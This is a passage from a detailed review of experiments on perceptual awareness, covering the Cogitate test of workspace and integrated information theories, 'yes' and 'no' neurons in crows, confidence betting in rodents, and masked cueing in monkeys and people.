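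Other evidence makes a purely motor explanation less likely. In *Conscious Perception and the Prefrontal Cortex*, Michel describes recordings by Thompson and Schall from the frontal eye field, a region that helps control gaze. Some of its neurons do not project to the brain structures that move the eyes, yet their activity varied with whether monkeys detected a masked stimulus. *The involvement of the human prefrontal cortex* tested people with electrodes in their brains on near-threshold images, using a design meant to minimise the influence of movement. Prefrontal activity was still higher on trials when the person was aware of the image.

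### Sudden or gradual

Slides from Dehaene's lecture course at the Collège de France (2026) still contrast "linear accumulation" in the visual cortex with "all-or-none ignition" in the prefrontal cortex. One way to test this contrast is to increase the strength of a stimulus in equal steps. Activity that tracks the stimulus should rise steadily, while activity that tracks awareness should stay flat below the threshold, jump at it and then level off.

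Cohen, Dembski and colleagues (2024), in *Neural signatures of visual awareness independent of postperceptual processing*, studied visual awareness in people using scalp recordings. They showed a face for about 8 milliseconds, then a masking image 17, 33, 50, 67 or 83 milliseconds after the face appeared. Participants never saw the face at the two shortest intervals, saw it half the time at 50 milliseconds and always saw it at the two longest. An early response over the back of the head rose roughly in line with the interval. A response over the front and centre of the head, 250 to 300 milliseconds after the face appeared, rose abruptly, as awareness did. It also rose abruptly when participants did not have to report faces and were only watching for green rings.

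The results only partly support the workspace theory. Its supporters had linked conscious access to a later wave, the P3b, and to a sustained late pattern of activity, but both appeared only when people had to report the faces. Cohen and colleagues conclude that awareness arises earlier than the workspace theory predicts, but later than predicted by theories that place it in sensory areas. They acknowledge that participants with little to do may still have thought about the faces or silently named them.

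Averages across trials cannot show whether the response jumps on a single trial, but variability can help. If activity has a low level L and a high level H, and a proportion p of trials reach the high level, or "ignite", its variance across trials is p(1 − p)(H − L)², plus ordinary noise. The first term is largest when half the trials ignite and zero when none or all do. If activity instead grows gradually with the stimulus, there is no reason for variability to peak at the threshold. *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing* reports that variability in people listening to sounds followed the pattern predicted by ignition, whether or not they had to give a report.

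Based on these experiments, a sudden change is fairly likely in people, at least for some kinds of stimulus. The evidence for a sudden change in monkeys comes mostly from averaged activity, and some findings from touch experiments suggest a gradual process. For example, parietal neurons in Pereira's patient fired more the surer the patient was of having felt a vibration. Ignition could still occur in that case if the ignited state varies in strength.

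### Whether awareness needs the frontal cortex

Neural responses that jump with awareness can occur outside the frontal cortex, and even those within it may be a consequence of awareness. Michel divides the field into prefrontalists, who think the prefrontal cortex is part of what makes perception conscious, and localists, who think activity in sensory areas is enough. He favours the prefrontalists. One of his examples is an experiment by Lau and Passingham in which people discriminated stimuli equally well in two conditions but reported seeing them more often in one. Only activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex differed with the reports. However, Michel accepts that brain scans can easily miss small differences in sensory areas. Sensory activity after the first 150 milliseconds also often varies with awareness.

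LeDoux and colleagues describe an experiment by Nakamura and Mishkin, who removed the frontal and parietal cortex on one side of monkeys' brains and disconnected the visual cortex from those regions on the other side. The monkeys behaved as if blind, although their visual cortex remained. This shows that the visual cortex can't guide behaviour by itself, but the monkeys may still have had visual experience and been unable to act on it. The surgery also disconnected the parietal cortex as well as the frontal cortex. Localists point out that damage to the prefrontal cortex does not abolish consciousness.

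The thalamus may also matter before the frontal cortex does. In *Human high-order thalamic nuclei gate conscious perception through the thalamofrontal loop* (2025), Fang, Dang and colleagues recorded from people with implanted electrodes. According to SciTechDaily, awareness-related activity began earlier and was stronger in the intralaminar and medial parts of the thalamus than in the prefrontal cortex, and the two regions synchronised as awareness began. Dehaene's model for the monkeys includes only the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eyes, so it cannot represent this possibility. However, doctors chose the electrode sites for medical reasons, and according to PsyPost's *Neuroscientists identify key gatekeeper of human consciousness*, the study does not rule out an important contribution from the cortex.

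### The Cogitate collaboration

The largest test so far came from Cogitate, a consortium of supporters of the workspace theory, supporters of its rival, integrated information theory, and neutral researchers. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself and places it mainly towards the back of the cortex. Both sides agreed on the predictions and the pass and fail criteria before the neutral researchers collected the data. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results from 256 people studied with brain scans, magnetic recordings or electrodes inside the skull.

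Participants watched clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and pressed a button for a few target images. The workspace theory predicted that the prefrontal cortex would carry information about what people saw, and that ignition would occur both when an image appeared and when it disappeared, because the content of consciousness changes at both moments.

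The prefrontal cortex did carry some information. A computer could tell faces from objects with about 70% accuracy using signals from electrodes implanted there, against more than 95% using signals from areas at the back of the brain. But the team found no information in the prefrontal cortex about which particular face or object was shown, and almost none about which way a face was turned, although participants could see both. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when an image appeared, but none showed the predicted pattern of responses at both onset and offset. An exploratory analysis found one that did, but it responded earlier than the theory predicted. Integrated information theory's prediction of sustained synchrony at the back of the cortex also failed.

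Defenders of the workspace theory dispute how damaging this is. *GNW theoretical framework and the 'Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace'* argues that the data confirmed a key prediction, a brief ignition 200 to 800 milliseconds after an image appeared, however long the image stayed. The missing response when the image disappeared is harder to reconcile with the theory. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that weak measurement can't be the reason, since the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when the same images appeared, and other areas responded when they disappeared.

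The workspace theory's predictions have since changed. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, say that the theory does not directly predict an ignition at offset, because one occurs only if the person is aware that the image has gone. They also say that the workspace actively maintains information for as long as the person is conscious of it, whereas in the Cogitate predictions it kept the information in a silent state between the two ignitions. The new account may be right, but it is harder to test, because researchers must separately establish whether a person noticed the image disappear.

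Cogitate matters less for detection experiments than its size suggests. Every image was easy to see, so there were no misses to compare with hits, and the results do not show whether ignition determines if someone notices a faint circle. They bear more on what the prefrontal cortex does once something is conscious. Michel distinguishes theories in which the prefrontal cortex holds its own copy of what a person sees from theories in which it works more like a light switch, making activity elsewhere conscious. The lack of detail in the prefrontal cortex is a serious problem for the first kind but much less of a problem for the second. Michel points out that the workspace theory could be read as either kind.

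Cogitate could not interfere with the prefrontal cortex. Gibbons and colleagues plan to stimulate it with current in macaques and switch it off with light in genetically modified mice, while recording from individual neurons there and at the back of the cortex. The workspace theory predicts that this interference will alter the information about a stimulus in the parietal cortex, while integrated information theory predicts that the information at the back will survive. The stimuli will again be easy to see, and the protocol assumes that the animals see them consciously. The experiments will therefore test whether information at the back of the cortex depends on the prefrontal cortex, but not whether a monkey with a disrupted prefrontal cortex would stop seeing the stimulus.

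## Crows that learn how to answer only after the stimulus has gone

The prefrontal activity in van Vugt's monkeys might have been preparation for an eye movement. An experimenter can rule this out by waiting until the stimulus has gone to show the animal which action means "present".

Nieder, Wagener and Rinnert (2020), in *A neural correlate of sensory consciousness in a corvid bird*, recorded from single neurons in the forebrains of two carrion crows that learned on each trial how to answer only after the stimulus had gone. Most evidence linking neural activity to awareness comes from the cerebral cortex of people and monkeys. Crows have no cerebral cortex, so the experiment also tested whether the same kind of activity occurs in a very different brain.

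### One trial

The crow sits on a perch in a dark box, facing a screen. An infrared light barrier registers a piece of reflective foil on its head, which shows whether the head is in position. Wagener and Nieder, in *Conscious Experience of Stimulus Presence and Absence Is Actively Encoded by Neurons*, reanalysed the same recordings in 2024 and describe the trial in detail:

1. A small white cross appears, and the crow starts the trial by moving its head into position.
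2. The screen goes black for 600 milliseconds.
3. On half of the trials, a grey square appears for 300 milliseconds. On the other half, the screen stays black.
4. The screen stays black for another 2.5 seconds.
5. A red or blue square appears. This is the rule cue, and it determines the correct answer. Within 800 milliseconds, the crow must either nod, which moves its head out of the light barrier, or keep still for the whole period.

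Correct answers earn birdseed pellets or mealworms. If the crow moves its head before the rule cue, the trial ends and does not count.

| | Red cue | Blue cue |
|---|---|---|
| Crow saw a square | Nod | Keep still |
| Crow saw no square | Keep still | Nod |

The computer picks the rule cue's colour at random and shows both colours equally often. A crow needs to nod on half the trials whether or not it has seen the square, so during the delay it has no reason to prepare a nod more often after a square than after a blank. A neuron that fired faster when the crow was preparing to nod would, on average, fire equally on "yes" and "no" trials. The rule cue doesn't control for other things, such as how much reward the bird expects, and the bird can still hold a conditional plan like "nod if it's red".

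The design also helps identify animals that stop trying, which would have been counted as answering "no" in Yoshida and Isa's task. Keeping still means "present" under the blue cue and "absent" under the red one, so a crow that never moved would answer "yes" on half the trials at every intensity, and its psychometric curve would be flat.

The disadvantage is that the crow can make a new kind of mistake. It may correctly register a blank and then forget it, or apply the wrong rule. If it answers at random on a proportion q of trials, and would otherwise answer "yes" on a proportion p, its overall rate of "yes" answers is

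(1 − q)p + q/2

With q at 4%, a crow that never imagined a square would still make false alarms on 2% of blank trials and miss 2% of obvious squares.

### Activity that comes to follow the answer

One crow completed 22,447 trials over 37 sessions, and the other 18,548 over 41. The experimenters showed squares at five intensities, which they adjusted for each bird. Both crows answered "yes" to the two brightest squares almost every time and to the two faintest about half the time. The share of "yes" answers rose with intensity in the usual S-shaped curve.

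The team recorded 480 neurons, 174 in one crow and 306 in the other. (A commentary by Güntürkün, discussed below, gives 488.) The neurons were in the nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL), an associative region of the bird forebrain that works much like the mammalian prefrontal cortex. At some point between the start of the stimulus period and the rule cue, 262 of them fired differently when the crow was shown a bright square and reported it than when it correctly answered a blank trial.

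These neurons might follow either the brightness of the square or the crow's answer, since on such trials the two go together. Near-threshold squares, which get both answers, make it possible to separate them. The team measured how much of the variation in a neuron's firing went with intensity and how much went with the answer, using a statistic called ω²:

ω² = (SS_factor − df × MSE) ÷ (SS_total + MSE)

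SS_total is the total variation in firing across trials, and SS_factor is the part associated with the factor. MSE is the leftover variation per degree of freedom, and df is the number of levels of the factor minus one. Subtracting df × MSE removes the variation that noise alone would contribute. If the total is 1,000, the answer accounts for 120 of it and MSE is 20, then ω² is 100/1,020, or about 10%.

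Activity across the recorded neurons mostly followed the square's intensity while it was on the screen, then mostly followed the crow's upcoming answer during the delay. A similar change took place from one brain area to the next in the monkeys' touch experiments, but over time within a single area in the crows. Nieder (2021) adds in *Consciousness without cortex* that neurons that responded to reported squares also responded on false alarms, when there was no square.

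The square lasted less than a third of a second, and if the crow had a visual experience of it, that experience presumably ended soon afterwards. Activity that still matches the crow's answer two seconds later is more likely to be a memory of having seen the square, or of having decided that there was one. Nieder would explain the lasting activity as ignition, but a brain that unconsciously sorted the trial into "square" or "no square" would also have to remember the result until the rule cue appeared.

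### "Yes" neurons and "no" neurons

*Conscious birds*, Maldarelli and Güntürkün's (2025) review of research on awareness in birds, describes the neurons in the 2020 study as silent when the crow reported no stimulus. Wagener and Nieder reanalyzed the same recordings and reached a different result. They looked for neurons that fired differently on bright squares the crow reported than on correct rejections and, in the same part of the trial, differently on near-threshold hits than on near-threshold misses. They called a neuron a "yes" neuron if, in both comparisons, it fired more when the crow answered "yes", and a "no" neuron if it fired more in both when the crow answered "no".

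The table shows how well each group separated the two answers, measured by choice probability. Wagener and Nieder reversed the scale for "no" neurons so that a higher number always means better separation.

| | Bright hits vs correct rejections | Near-threshold hits vs misses | False alarms vs correct rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus period, 3 "yes" neurons | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Stimulus period, 17 "no" neurons | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
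| Delay, 19 "yes" neurons | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Delay, 28 "no" neurons | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.56 |

About 5% of neurons would pass the second test by chance, or about eight of the 155 that passed the first test in the stimulus period and eight of the 165 that passed it in the delay. Wagener and Nieder found 21 in the stimulus period (including one that fitted neither type) and 47 in the delay, so most of the delay neurons are probably genuine. The three "yes" neurons in the stimulus period could easily be chance findings.

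The average in the middle column is less impressive than it looks, because Wagener and Nieder selected these neurons for separating near-threshold hits from misses, so it was bound to be above 0.5. They also pooled two faint intensities. If the crows detected the brighter one a little more often, the squares were slightly brighter on average in hits than in misses, and a neuron that responded only to brightness would separate the two a little.

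The false alarms avoid both problems, because they were not used in the selection and nothing was on the screen. The scores in that column are low but significantly above chance for every group except the three "yes" neurons. A choice probability of 0.56 means that the centres of the two distributions of firing rates are only about 0.2 standard deviations apart. The scores may understate the effect, because some false alarms will have come from crows that correctly registered a blank and then misapplied the rule. The crows' responses to bright squares show that such slips were rare, but false alarms were rare too, so slips could account for a fair share of them.

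Wagener and Nieder conclude that "no" neurons actively signal absence, but this is better supported for the delay than for the stimulus period. When a crow saw a square, the "no" neurons' firing dropped below its spontaneous level. Before a square could appear, their firing was no higher than before the trial began (5.59 against 5.68 impulses per second). A neuron that fires at its ordinary rate when nothing happens and fires less when a square appears is signalling the square. The comparison of firing rates also must have included some "yes" neurons, because it covered 66 neurons and there were at most 45 "no" neurons.

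The "no" neurons raised their firing on correct rejections an average of 408 milliseconds after a square would have appeared, whereas "yes" neurons responded to bright squares after 179 milliseconds. Wagener and Nieder suggest that absence-related activity is less precisely timed because no outside event triggers it. The stimulus period was over by 408 milliseconds, which fits their view that the signal for absence arises mainly in the delay, at a later stage than sensory processing.

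Information about the answer rose and fell in both groups. In the "no" neurons, it rose just after a sharp rise in information about intensity, faded in the first half of the delay and increased again towards the end, when the information about intensity had gone. In the "yes" neurons, both kinds of information fluctuated until shortly before the rule cue, when only information about the answer remained.

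Finally, Wagener and Nieder trained two classifiers, programs that learn to sort data into two groups, one on the firing of 21 "yes" neurons and the other on the firing of 41 "no" neurons. Both learned to distinguish "yes" from "no" answers using only near-threshold squares. The researchers then tested them on bright squares that the crows reported and on correct rejections, repeating the procedure 1,000 times with different trials. Both classifiers did best shortly after the stimulus and again late in the delay. The firing patterns that separate the two answers to a faint square therefore also separate an obvious square from a blank.

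This would also be true if the neurons merely followed the strength of the internal signal in signal detection theory. The classifier test shows that the neurons use a common scale for faint squares, bright squares and blanks, but not whether that scale measures evidence or experience.

### Absence in the brains of monkeys and people

Nieder's laboratory had already found neurons in macaques that signal the absence of a stimulus. Merten and Nieder (2012), in *Active encoding of decisions about stimulus absence in primate prefrontal cortex neurons*, note that sensory evidence in a detection task can support the answer "present" but, by definition, not "absent". Yet they found a second set of prefrontal neurons that actively encoded absence. According to Wagener and Nieder, these signals occurred mostly in the delay after a missed stimulus, much as in the crows.

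Merten and Nieder link the finding to the kind of decision the monkeys had to make. In earlier experiments, a decision was a choice between actions, but their monkeys had to hold a decision without tying it to a movement. They suggest that the brain does this by turning "present" and "absent" into two abstract categories, each with its own neurons. This would explain why de Lafuente Flores found no neurons that increased their firing for "absent" in the vibration task, where the monkeys could plan from the start to press the "absent" button and change their plan only if they felt something. But he recorded mostly from areas that help to plan movements, and Merten and Nieder recorded from the prefrontal cortex, so the recording site could explain the difference as well as the task.

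Wagener and Nieder also cite the finding by Pereira's team that a few of their patient's parietal neurons fired more for missed vibrations than for felt ones. This is weaker support because the patient pressed a key only on hits, so a neuron that became less active before a key press would have given the same result.

### What an active "absent" signal means for theories of awareness

Many experiments on awareness use trials on which the subject notices nothing as a baseline. De Lafuente Flores described "absent" as the default answer, and in Dehaene's model a miss is a trial on which the signal dies away before it causes ignition. But if the brain has neurons that increase their firing for "absent", subtracting activity on misses from activity on hits mixes a signal for presence with the loss of a signal for absence.

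Recording several neurons together could hide a difference between hits and misses. Suppose a "yes" neuron fires 10 times per second on hits and 6 times on misses, and a "no" neuron does the reverse. An electrode that picks up both records 16 impulses per second on every trial. The miss fraction that van Vugt and colleagues used would be 100%, as though the area responded identically to seen and unseen stimuli, even though each neuron distinguishes them. Their recordings still showed more prefrontal activity on hits, but the problem could hide a difference elsewhere. Brain imaging is more prone to this problem because it averages over far more neurons.

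"No" neurons are compatible with signal detection theory. If a "yes" neuron fires faster the further the internal signal is above the criterion, a "no" neuron could fire faster the further it is below. The "no" neuron would then mirror the "yes" neuron and add no information about the stimulus, but it could help distinguish a judgement that the screen was blank from a lapse of attention. In a brain with only "yes" neurons, silence might mean either, whereas in a brain with both kinds, an animal that was not paying attention might have neither active.

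The consequences are greater for the workspace theory, because Wagener and Nieder propose that the absence of a stimulus can also cause ignition, through "no" neurons, as long as "nothing" is a category that matters to the animal. Ignition would then occur on both hits and misses, with different contents, so experimenters could no longer tell from ignition alone whether the animal noticed the stimulus. They would have to know which neurons ignited. A similar difficulty arose in the Cogitate dispute over whether the disappearance of an image causes ignition.

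Wagener and Nieder describe the activity of "no" neurons as the encoding of a conscious experience of absence. Experiencing that there is no square is different from not experiencing a square. A person watching a dark screen for a flash may well experience the flash's absence. The crow might also experience absence, but its "no" neurons would behave the same way if it merely classified the trial. An active signal for absence doesn't require experience, since a smoke alarm could have a green lamp that lights up when the air is clear.

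Wagener and Nieder's account of how the "no" neurons arise makes the simpler reading easier to accept. They refer to a model in which initially unselective neurons become selective through reward. The neurons' firing varies at random, some of this variation coincides with rewarded choices, and learning strengthens the link. A crow that earns food for responding correctly to "nothing" might develop "no" neurons in this way. Wagener and Nieder also compare these neurons to ones that respond most to the number zero, which researchers have found in crows and monkeys and which arise even in artificial neural networks for recognising objects. Neither the learning model nor the comparison with zero requires an experience of absence.

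### What the crow results show about birds

Nieder and colleagues call the neurons an empirical marker of consciousness in birds. Güntürkün (2021) agrees in *The conscious crow*, a commentary on the study. He argues that researchers accept activity that follows the report rather than the stimulus as a neural correlate of visual consciousness in people and monkeys, so they should accept it in crows too. He also emphasises that the rule cue excludes motor preparation as an explanation for the activity.

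The argument is fair as a demand for consistency, and the crow experiment controls for motor preparation better than van Vugt's does. But, as in the monkey experiments, the neurons may encode a decision without any conscious experience. The comparison with people, who can say what they felt, is also much weaker for crows than for monkeys, because birds and mammals have evolved separately for about 320 million years.

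Nieder argues that birds and mammals evolved the relevant brain regions independently. In mammals, the cortex grows from the upper part of the embryonic pallium, the tissue that forms the roof of the forebrain. Most of a bird's pallium, including the NCL, grows from a lower part. The NCL has no cortex-like layers, and its neuron types have no counterpart in the mammalian cortex. He concludes that if crows are conscious, consciousness doesn't require a cortex. It may depend instead on the pattern of connections, with highly connected hubs that link specialised regions and signals that travel in both directions.

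Güntürkün is more cautious about dismissing the cortex. Another study in the same issue of *Science* found that sensory areas of the bird forebrain have layers and columns similar to those of the cortex. The NCL does not, but the sensory areas that feed into it might contribute to awareness. Nieder and colleagues consider whether consciousness came from a common ancestor or evolved independently in different vertebrates, and Güntürkün adds a third possibility. Some invertebrates also have brain networks of the kind that the workspace theory requires, so consciousness in its most basic form might be a fairly ordinary ability to keep track of what matters at the moment, without a rich mental life.

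In 2025, Maldarelli and Güntürkün concluded that the 2020 results do not favour any one theory of consciousness. Under the workspace theory, the NCL activity would be a correlate of awareness, though they think the "no" neurons could extend or challenge the theory. Recurrent processing theory attributes experience to signals that travel back and forth within sensory areas, so basic seeing would occur in the crow's visual areas, and the NCL would be the stage at which the crow can remember and report what it saw. Under integrated information theory, the NCL activity would be part of doing the task. Supporters of that theory would want to measure how complex the brain's response to stimulation is, which nobody had yet done in birds.

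So many theories can accommodate the data partly because there is so little of it. The two crows were hand-raised, one-year-old males from the laboratory's own breeding facility, and all the electrodes were in the left NCL. Maldarelli and Güntürkün's review, published in November 2025, discusses two studies of bird neurons and sensory awareness, from 2020 and 2024, but the second reanalyses the first, so both are based on the same experiment.

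Recording from visual areas and the NCL at the same time would help test the workspace theory, which predicts that visual areas respond to missed squares as well as seen ones, while the NCL responds only to those seen. Experiments that show the two eyes conflicting images, which are common in research on people and monkeys, would test whether NCL activity follows which of two visible images a bird sees. Researchers had not tried them in birds by the time of the review, although pigeons do alternate between two interpretations of an ambiguous moving pattern.

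The crow studies also did not manipulate brain activity. The touch experiments did, but their currents might have acted on the movement, because "present" was always the same button press. With a rule cue, an experimenter could stimulate the NCL during the delay, before the crow knows how to answer. If the current made the crow nod more often under the red cue and keep still more often under the blue one, it would have changed what the crow remembered about the stimulus. If it only made the crow more likely to nod, nodding would increase under both cues.

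## Confidence bets and masked cues as checks on the yes/no answer

The rule cue separated each crow's answer from the movement that expressed it, but the crow still gave only one answer per trial, with no second response to confirm or contradict it. G.Y. gave a second response using the commentary keys. Animals can give one without a key, for example by betting on the answer they have just given.

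### Waiting as a bet

People are usually confident about what they consciously see, whereas people with blindsight feel that they are guessing even when they are right. *Towards a comparative science of emotion*, a review of affect and consciousness in humans and animals, draws this contrast and cautions that none of the animal evidence is definitive proof of consciousness. Still, if an animal stakes more on its right answers than on its wrong ones, it may be keeping track of whether it saw anything.

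In the simplest bet, the animal can take the test, which earns a large reward for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, or skip it for a small but certain reward. An animal that mostly skips trials it would have got wrong seems to know when it is likely to fail. But it may only have learned that it earns little by taking the test when the stimulus is faint, and treat "faint" as a third kind of stimulus with its own best response.

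Waiting time gives a finer measure, because the animal can stake a little or a lot. *Contributions of anterior cingulate cortex and basolateral amygdala to decision confidence* describes rats that looked at a striped patch hidden in visual noise and poked one of two compartments to indicate whether the stripes were horizontal or vertical. The reward came after a delay, and only on some trials, and a rat could either wait or give up and start a new trial.

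How long should an animal wait? Suppose that a right answer always earns a reward after a random delay, with the same chance of arriving at every moment until it comes, and that a wrong answer earns nothing. The longer the animal waits in vain, the less likely it is that it answered correctly. If its initial probability of being right is p and the average delay is T, then after time t without a reward

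odds of being right = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × e^(−t/T)

The animal should give up when these odds fall to some level, o, at which a new trial is the better investment. Solving for t gives the best waiting time:

t = T × [ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) − ln(o)]

If the average delay is 3 seconds and o is one third, an animal that is 90% likely to be right should wait about 10 seconds, and one that is 60% likely to be right should wait about 4.5 seconds.

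In signal detection theory, if half the trials are blank and the cut-off is at the midpoint, the first logarithm equals d′ multiplied by the distance between the internal signal and the cut-off. An animal could therefore bet perfectly by waiting longer the further its signal was from the cut-off, without inspecting its own experience or even having any. The model that Pereira's team fitted to touch detection computes confidence in much the same way.

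The rat experiment included pairs of stimuli that the rats identified equally well but with different confidence. The experimenters made these pairs by varying the contrast of the patch relative to the noise and the overall contrast of both. Signal strength alone can produce this difference in confidence, so the result doesn't show that confidence is anything more. Suppose that raising the overall contrast doubles both the average signal and its variability. The rat will be right equally often, but its signals will lie twice as far from the cut-off. If it bets on the raw distance, it will wait longer even though it is no more likely to be right.

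Confidence bets could be the most useful check when the animal answers "no". If a monkey without V1 touched the blank square and then waited a long time for its reward, it would seem sure that there had been no light. A short wait would suggest that it suspected there had been one. The slow responses of the monkeys in the follow-up experiment also suggested this. Such waits would need careful interpretation, because confidence that a stimulus was absent may have a different source from confidence that it was present. In the patient studied by Pereira and colleagues, confidence ratings averaged 2.46 out of 3 after hits and 2.00 after misses. The activity of the recorded parietal neurons correlated with confidence after hits (0.58) but not reliably after misses (−0.15).

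People's bets also do not always match their awareness. G.Y., for example, bet equally readily in both visual fields but reported far less awareness in the blind one. An animal's willingness to bet is therefore weak evidence that it saw the stimulus, even if the bet reflects the animal's knowledge of its own accuracy.

### Confident false alarms in mice

In *Striatal dopamine mediates hallucination-like perception in mice*, Schmack, Bosc and colleagues (2021) used waiting time to identify false alarms in which the animal seemed confident. Mice listened for a sound in noise, answered whether it was there, and then waited for their reward. The team called a false alarm followed by a long wait a hallucination-like percept, and compared the mice with people who did a similar task.

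People who reported more hallucinations made these confident false alarms more often. Mice made them more often after treatments linked to hallucinations, such as ketamine, which causes psychosis-like experiences in people, as Schmack explains in a workshop summary printed in *Antibody-mediated autoimmunity in symptom-based disorders*. The false alarms were associated with activity in dopamine circuits that reach the striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain. Haloperidol, an antipsychotic that blocks dopamine, abolished them.

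An animal can make a false alarm by guessing or misapplying the rule, so ordinary false alarms are a poor model of hallucination. *Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability*, a 2025 review, argues that confident false alarms are a better model, because people with psychosis are typically convinced by what they hallucinate. It also reports that people prone to hallucinations answer "yes" more often whether or not a stimulus is present. In signal detection terms, that is a lower criterion, which could reflect a phantom signal or a greater readiness to say "yes".

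Confidence helps to separate these. The table describes an observer who starts with a d′ of 1.5 and a cut-off at the midpoint, and whose "yes" counts as confident when the observer's evidence makes a stimulus at least 82% likely. It shows the proportion of blank trials that end in false alarms, and in confident false alarms, after different changes.

| | False alarms | Confident false alarms |
|---|---|---|
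| Starting point | 23% | 4% |
| Says "yes" more readily, but is no easier to convince | 39% | 4% |
| Expects a stimulus on two thirds of trials instead of half | 39% | 10% |
| Has a phantom signal of 0.46 added on every trial | 39% | 10% |

The second row shows the strategy of someone who answers "yes" to avoid a fine. Their extra false alarms rest on weak evidence, so they would bet low on them. A rise in confident false alarms is therefore evidence against mere readiness to say "yes", and yes/no answers alone can't provide that evidence.

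But the last two rows are identical. An observer who expects more stimuli should treat the same faint signal as better evidence and bet more on it, and need not hear anything extra to do so. The researchers also favour expectation as the mechanism. According to Bownds (2021), in *How dopamine leads to hallucinations*, researchers attribute hallucinations to an imbalance in which prior expectations outweigh the evidence of the senses. Adam Kepecs, the study's senior author, similarly suggests in WashU's press release *Mice with hallucination-like behaviors reveal insight into psychotic illness* that the higher an animal's baseline dopamine, the more it relies on its prior beliefs. A mouse that relies more on its prior beliefs could hear a tone in the noise, or could merely conclude that there was one.

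The human data are the main reason to prefer the first reading. *Expectation Cues and False Percepts Generate Stimulus-Specific Activity in Distinct Layers* reports a separate online experiment with 100 people, which similarly found that confident false percepts of striped patterns predicted the severity of people's everyday hallucinations on a questionnaire. In that experiment, the validity of a preceding cue did not affect confidence, which counts a little against the idea that confident false percepts are merely strong expectations. But only 22 participants worked out what the cue meant, and a mouse that has done a task for weeks may have much firmer expectations. Both correlations are also across people, so someone who tends to be sure of mistaken answers might have many confident false alarms and a high questionnaire score without having hallucinated on any trial.

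Waiting times have another weakness, especially in drug experiments. In the formula above, the best waiting time depends on o, which depends on how much the animal wants to start the next trial. A drug that made a mouse less eager for rewards could therefore change its waits without changing how sure it was. Comparing waits after false alarms with waits after other answers under the same drug can remove much of this problem.

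### A cue that helps when visible and misleads when masked

A stronger signal usually has more of the same effect as a weaker one. If a clear stimulus and a barely visible one push behaviour in opposite directions, the brain may be handling them in different ways. Crump and Birch give an example from human psychology in *Separating conscious and unconscious perception in animals*, a commentary on an experiment of this kind. Experimenters show people the word SPICE, then ask them to complete SPI… with a different word. People who consciously saw SPICE tend to write something like SPIKE, but those for whom it flashed by too quickly to notice tend to write SPICE.

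Ben-Haim, Dal Monte and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling perceptual awareness from nonconscious processing in rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta)*, developed a nonverbal version and tested it on four monkeys and 145 people. The subject looks at the centre of a screen. A star appears on one side, and then a target always appears on the other, so a subject that learns this rule can start looking the right way early. The star stays on for 250 milliseconds on some trials and for 17 or 33 on others. For comparison, the experimenters also showed stars that gave no information about the target's side.

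Both species reached the target faster after long cues than after short ones. They also reached it faster after a long informative star than after a long uninformative one, so they had learned the rule. When the stars were short, they were slower after the informative star than after the uninformative one. The informative star seems to have drawn their attention to its own side, which was always the wrong side. The human participants reported not seeing the short stars.

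The team found the same reversal when subjects had to choose instead of look. *Unfolding Conscious Awareness from Non-Conscious Perception in Non-Human Animals* (2021), a conference summary, describes a game in which the reward was always in the treasure chest opposite the star. The 36 human participants quickly learned to use a star they could see, but with masked stars they did worse than chance (p = 0.021). Monkeys chose correctly on 43.5% of trials with masked stars and did not improve over hundreds of trials. If a monkey guessed whenever the star failed to attract it, then the star attracted it on about 13% of trials, since half of the remaining 87% is 43.5%. The effect is small, but the probability of such a result by chance was about 0.0002.

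The chest game resembles the test in which G.Y. had to name the place where a patch had *not* appeared. In both, a subject who is aware of the stimulus can use it to choose the other location, and scoring below 50% shows that the stimulus had an effect the subject could not control. A yes/no task can't show this. If a monkey answered "no" to a 17-millisecond star, it might have received no signal at all, or a signal that reached its eye movements but not its answer, and the cueing task can distinguish these cases. The two measures would conflict if a monkey answered "yes" to 33-millisecond stars but still chose the chest on the star's side. That would suggest that it guessed "yes" because it was drawn toward the star, not because it saw it. The experiments did not test this, because the monkeys gave no yes/no answer about the stars.

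### Awareness or a stronger signal

The long star was also a stronger stimulus, so it may have been easier to learn from even without awareness. The reversal doesn't rule this out. Suppose, with invented figures, that any star the eye registers draws attention and slows the response by 10 milliseconds, and that the rule speeds it up by 50 milliseconds whenever the star is strong enough to enter working memory. If short stars enter working memory on 5% of trials and long ones on 90%, short stars slow the subject down by 7.5 milliseconds on average and long ones speed it up by 35. This account needs two processes with different thresholds, but neither has to be conscious. Gutfreund (2024), in *Neuroscience of animal consciousness*, similarly suggests that a sufficiently noticeable stimulus can enter working memory and call on processes that suppress the innate tendency to look at a flash. Gutfreund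 also argues that checking the test against human reports is circular, an objection that applies to trained answers more generally.

Ben-Haim's team tested the signal-strength explanation in people. Partway through the task, they told some participants about the masked stars. Many then began to see them and did almost as well as participants with long stars, although the stars had not changed. In another version, participants knew the rule from the start, so they had nothing to learn. They still did better than chance when they reported seeing the star and worse than chance when they reported not seeing it.

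These are good controls, though the first is less decisive than Crump and Birch suggest. They write that informing participants did not increase signal strength. Informing people did not change the light on the screen, but it told them what to look for, and attention can strengthen the signal inside the brain. In the faint-patch experiment described earlier, drawing attention to the right place made a patch look stronger. The second control has a similar gap, since the star's signal probably happened to be stronger on the trials where people reported seeing it.

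Nobody could tell the monkeys about the stars, so Crump and Birch point out that the argument for macaques rests on analogy. If signal strength is an implausible explanation in people, it is also implausible in a closely related animal with a similar brain. They find this persuasive, but only because macaques were already excellent candidates for consciousness. Crump and Birch (2022) add in *Animal Consciousness* that masked stimuli do not reliably produce human-like patterns even in rats, so the analogy would be much less useful for bees or octopuses.

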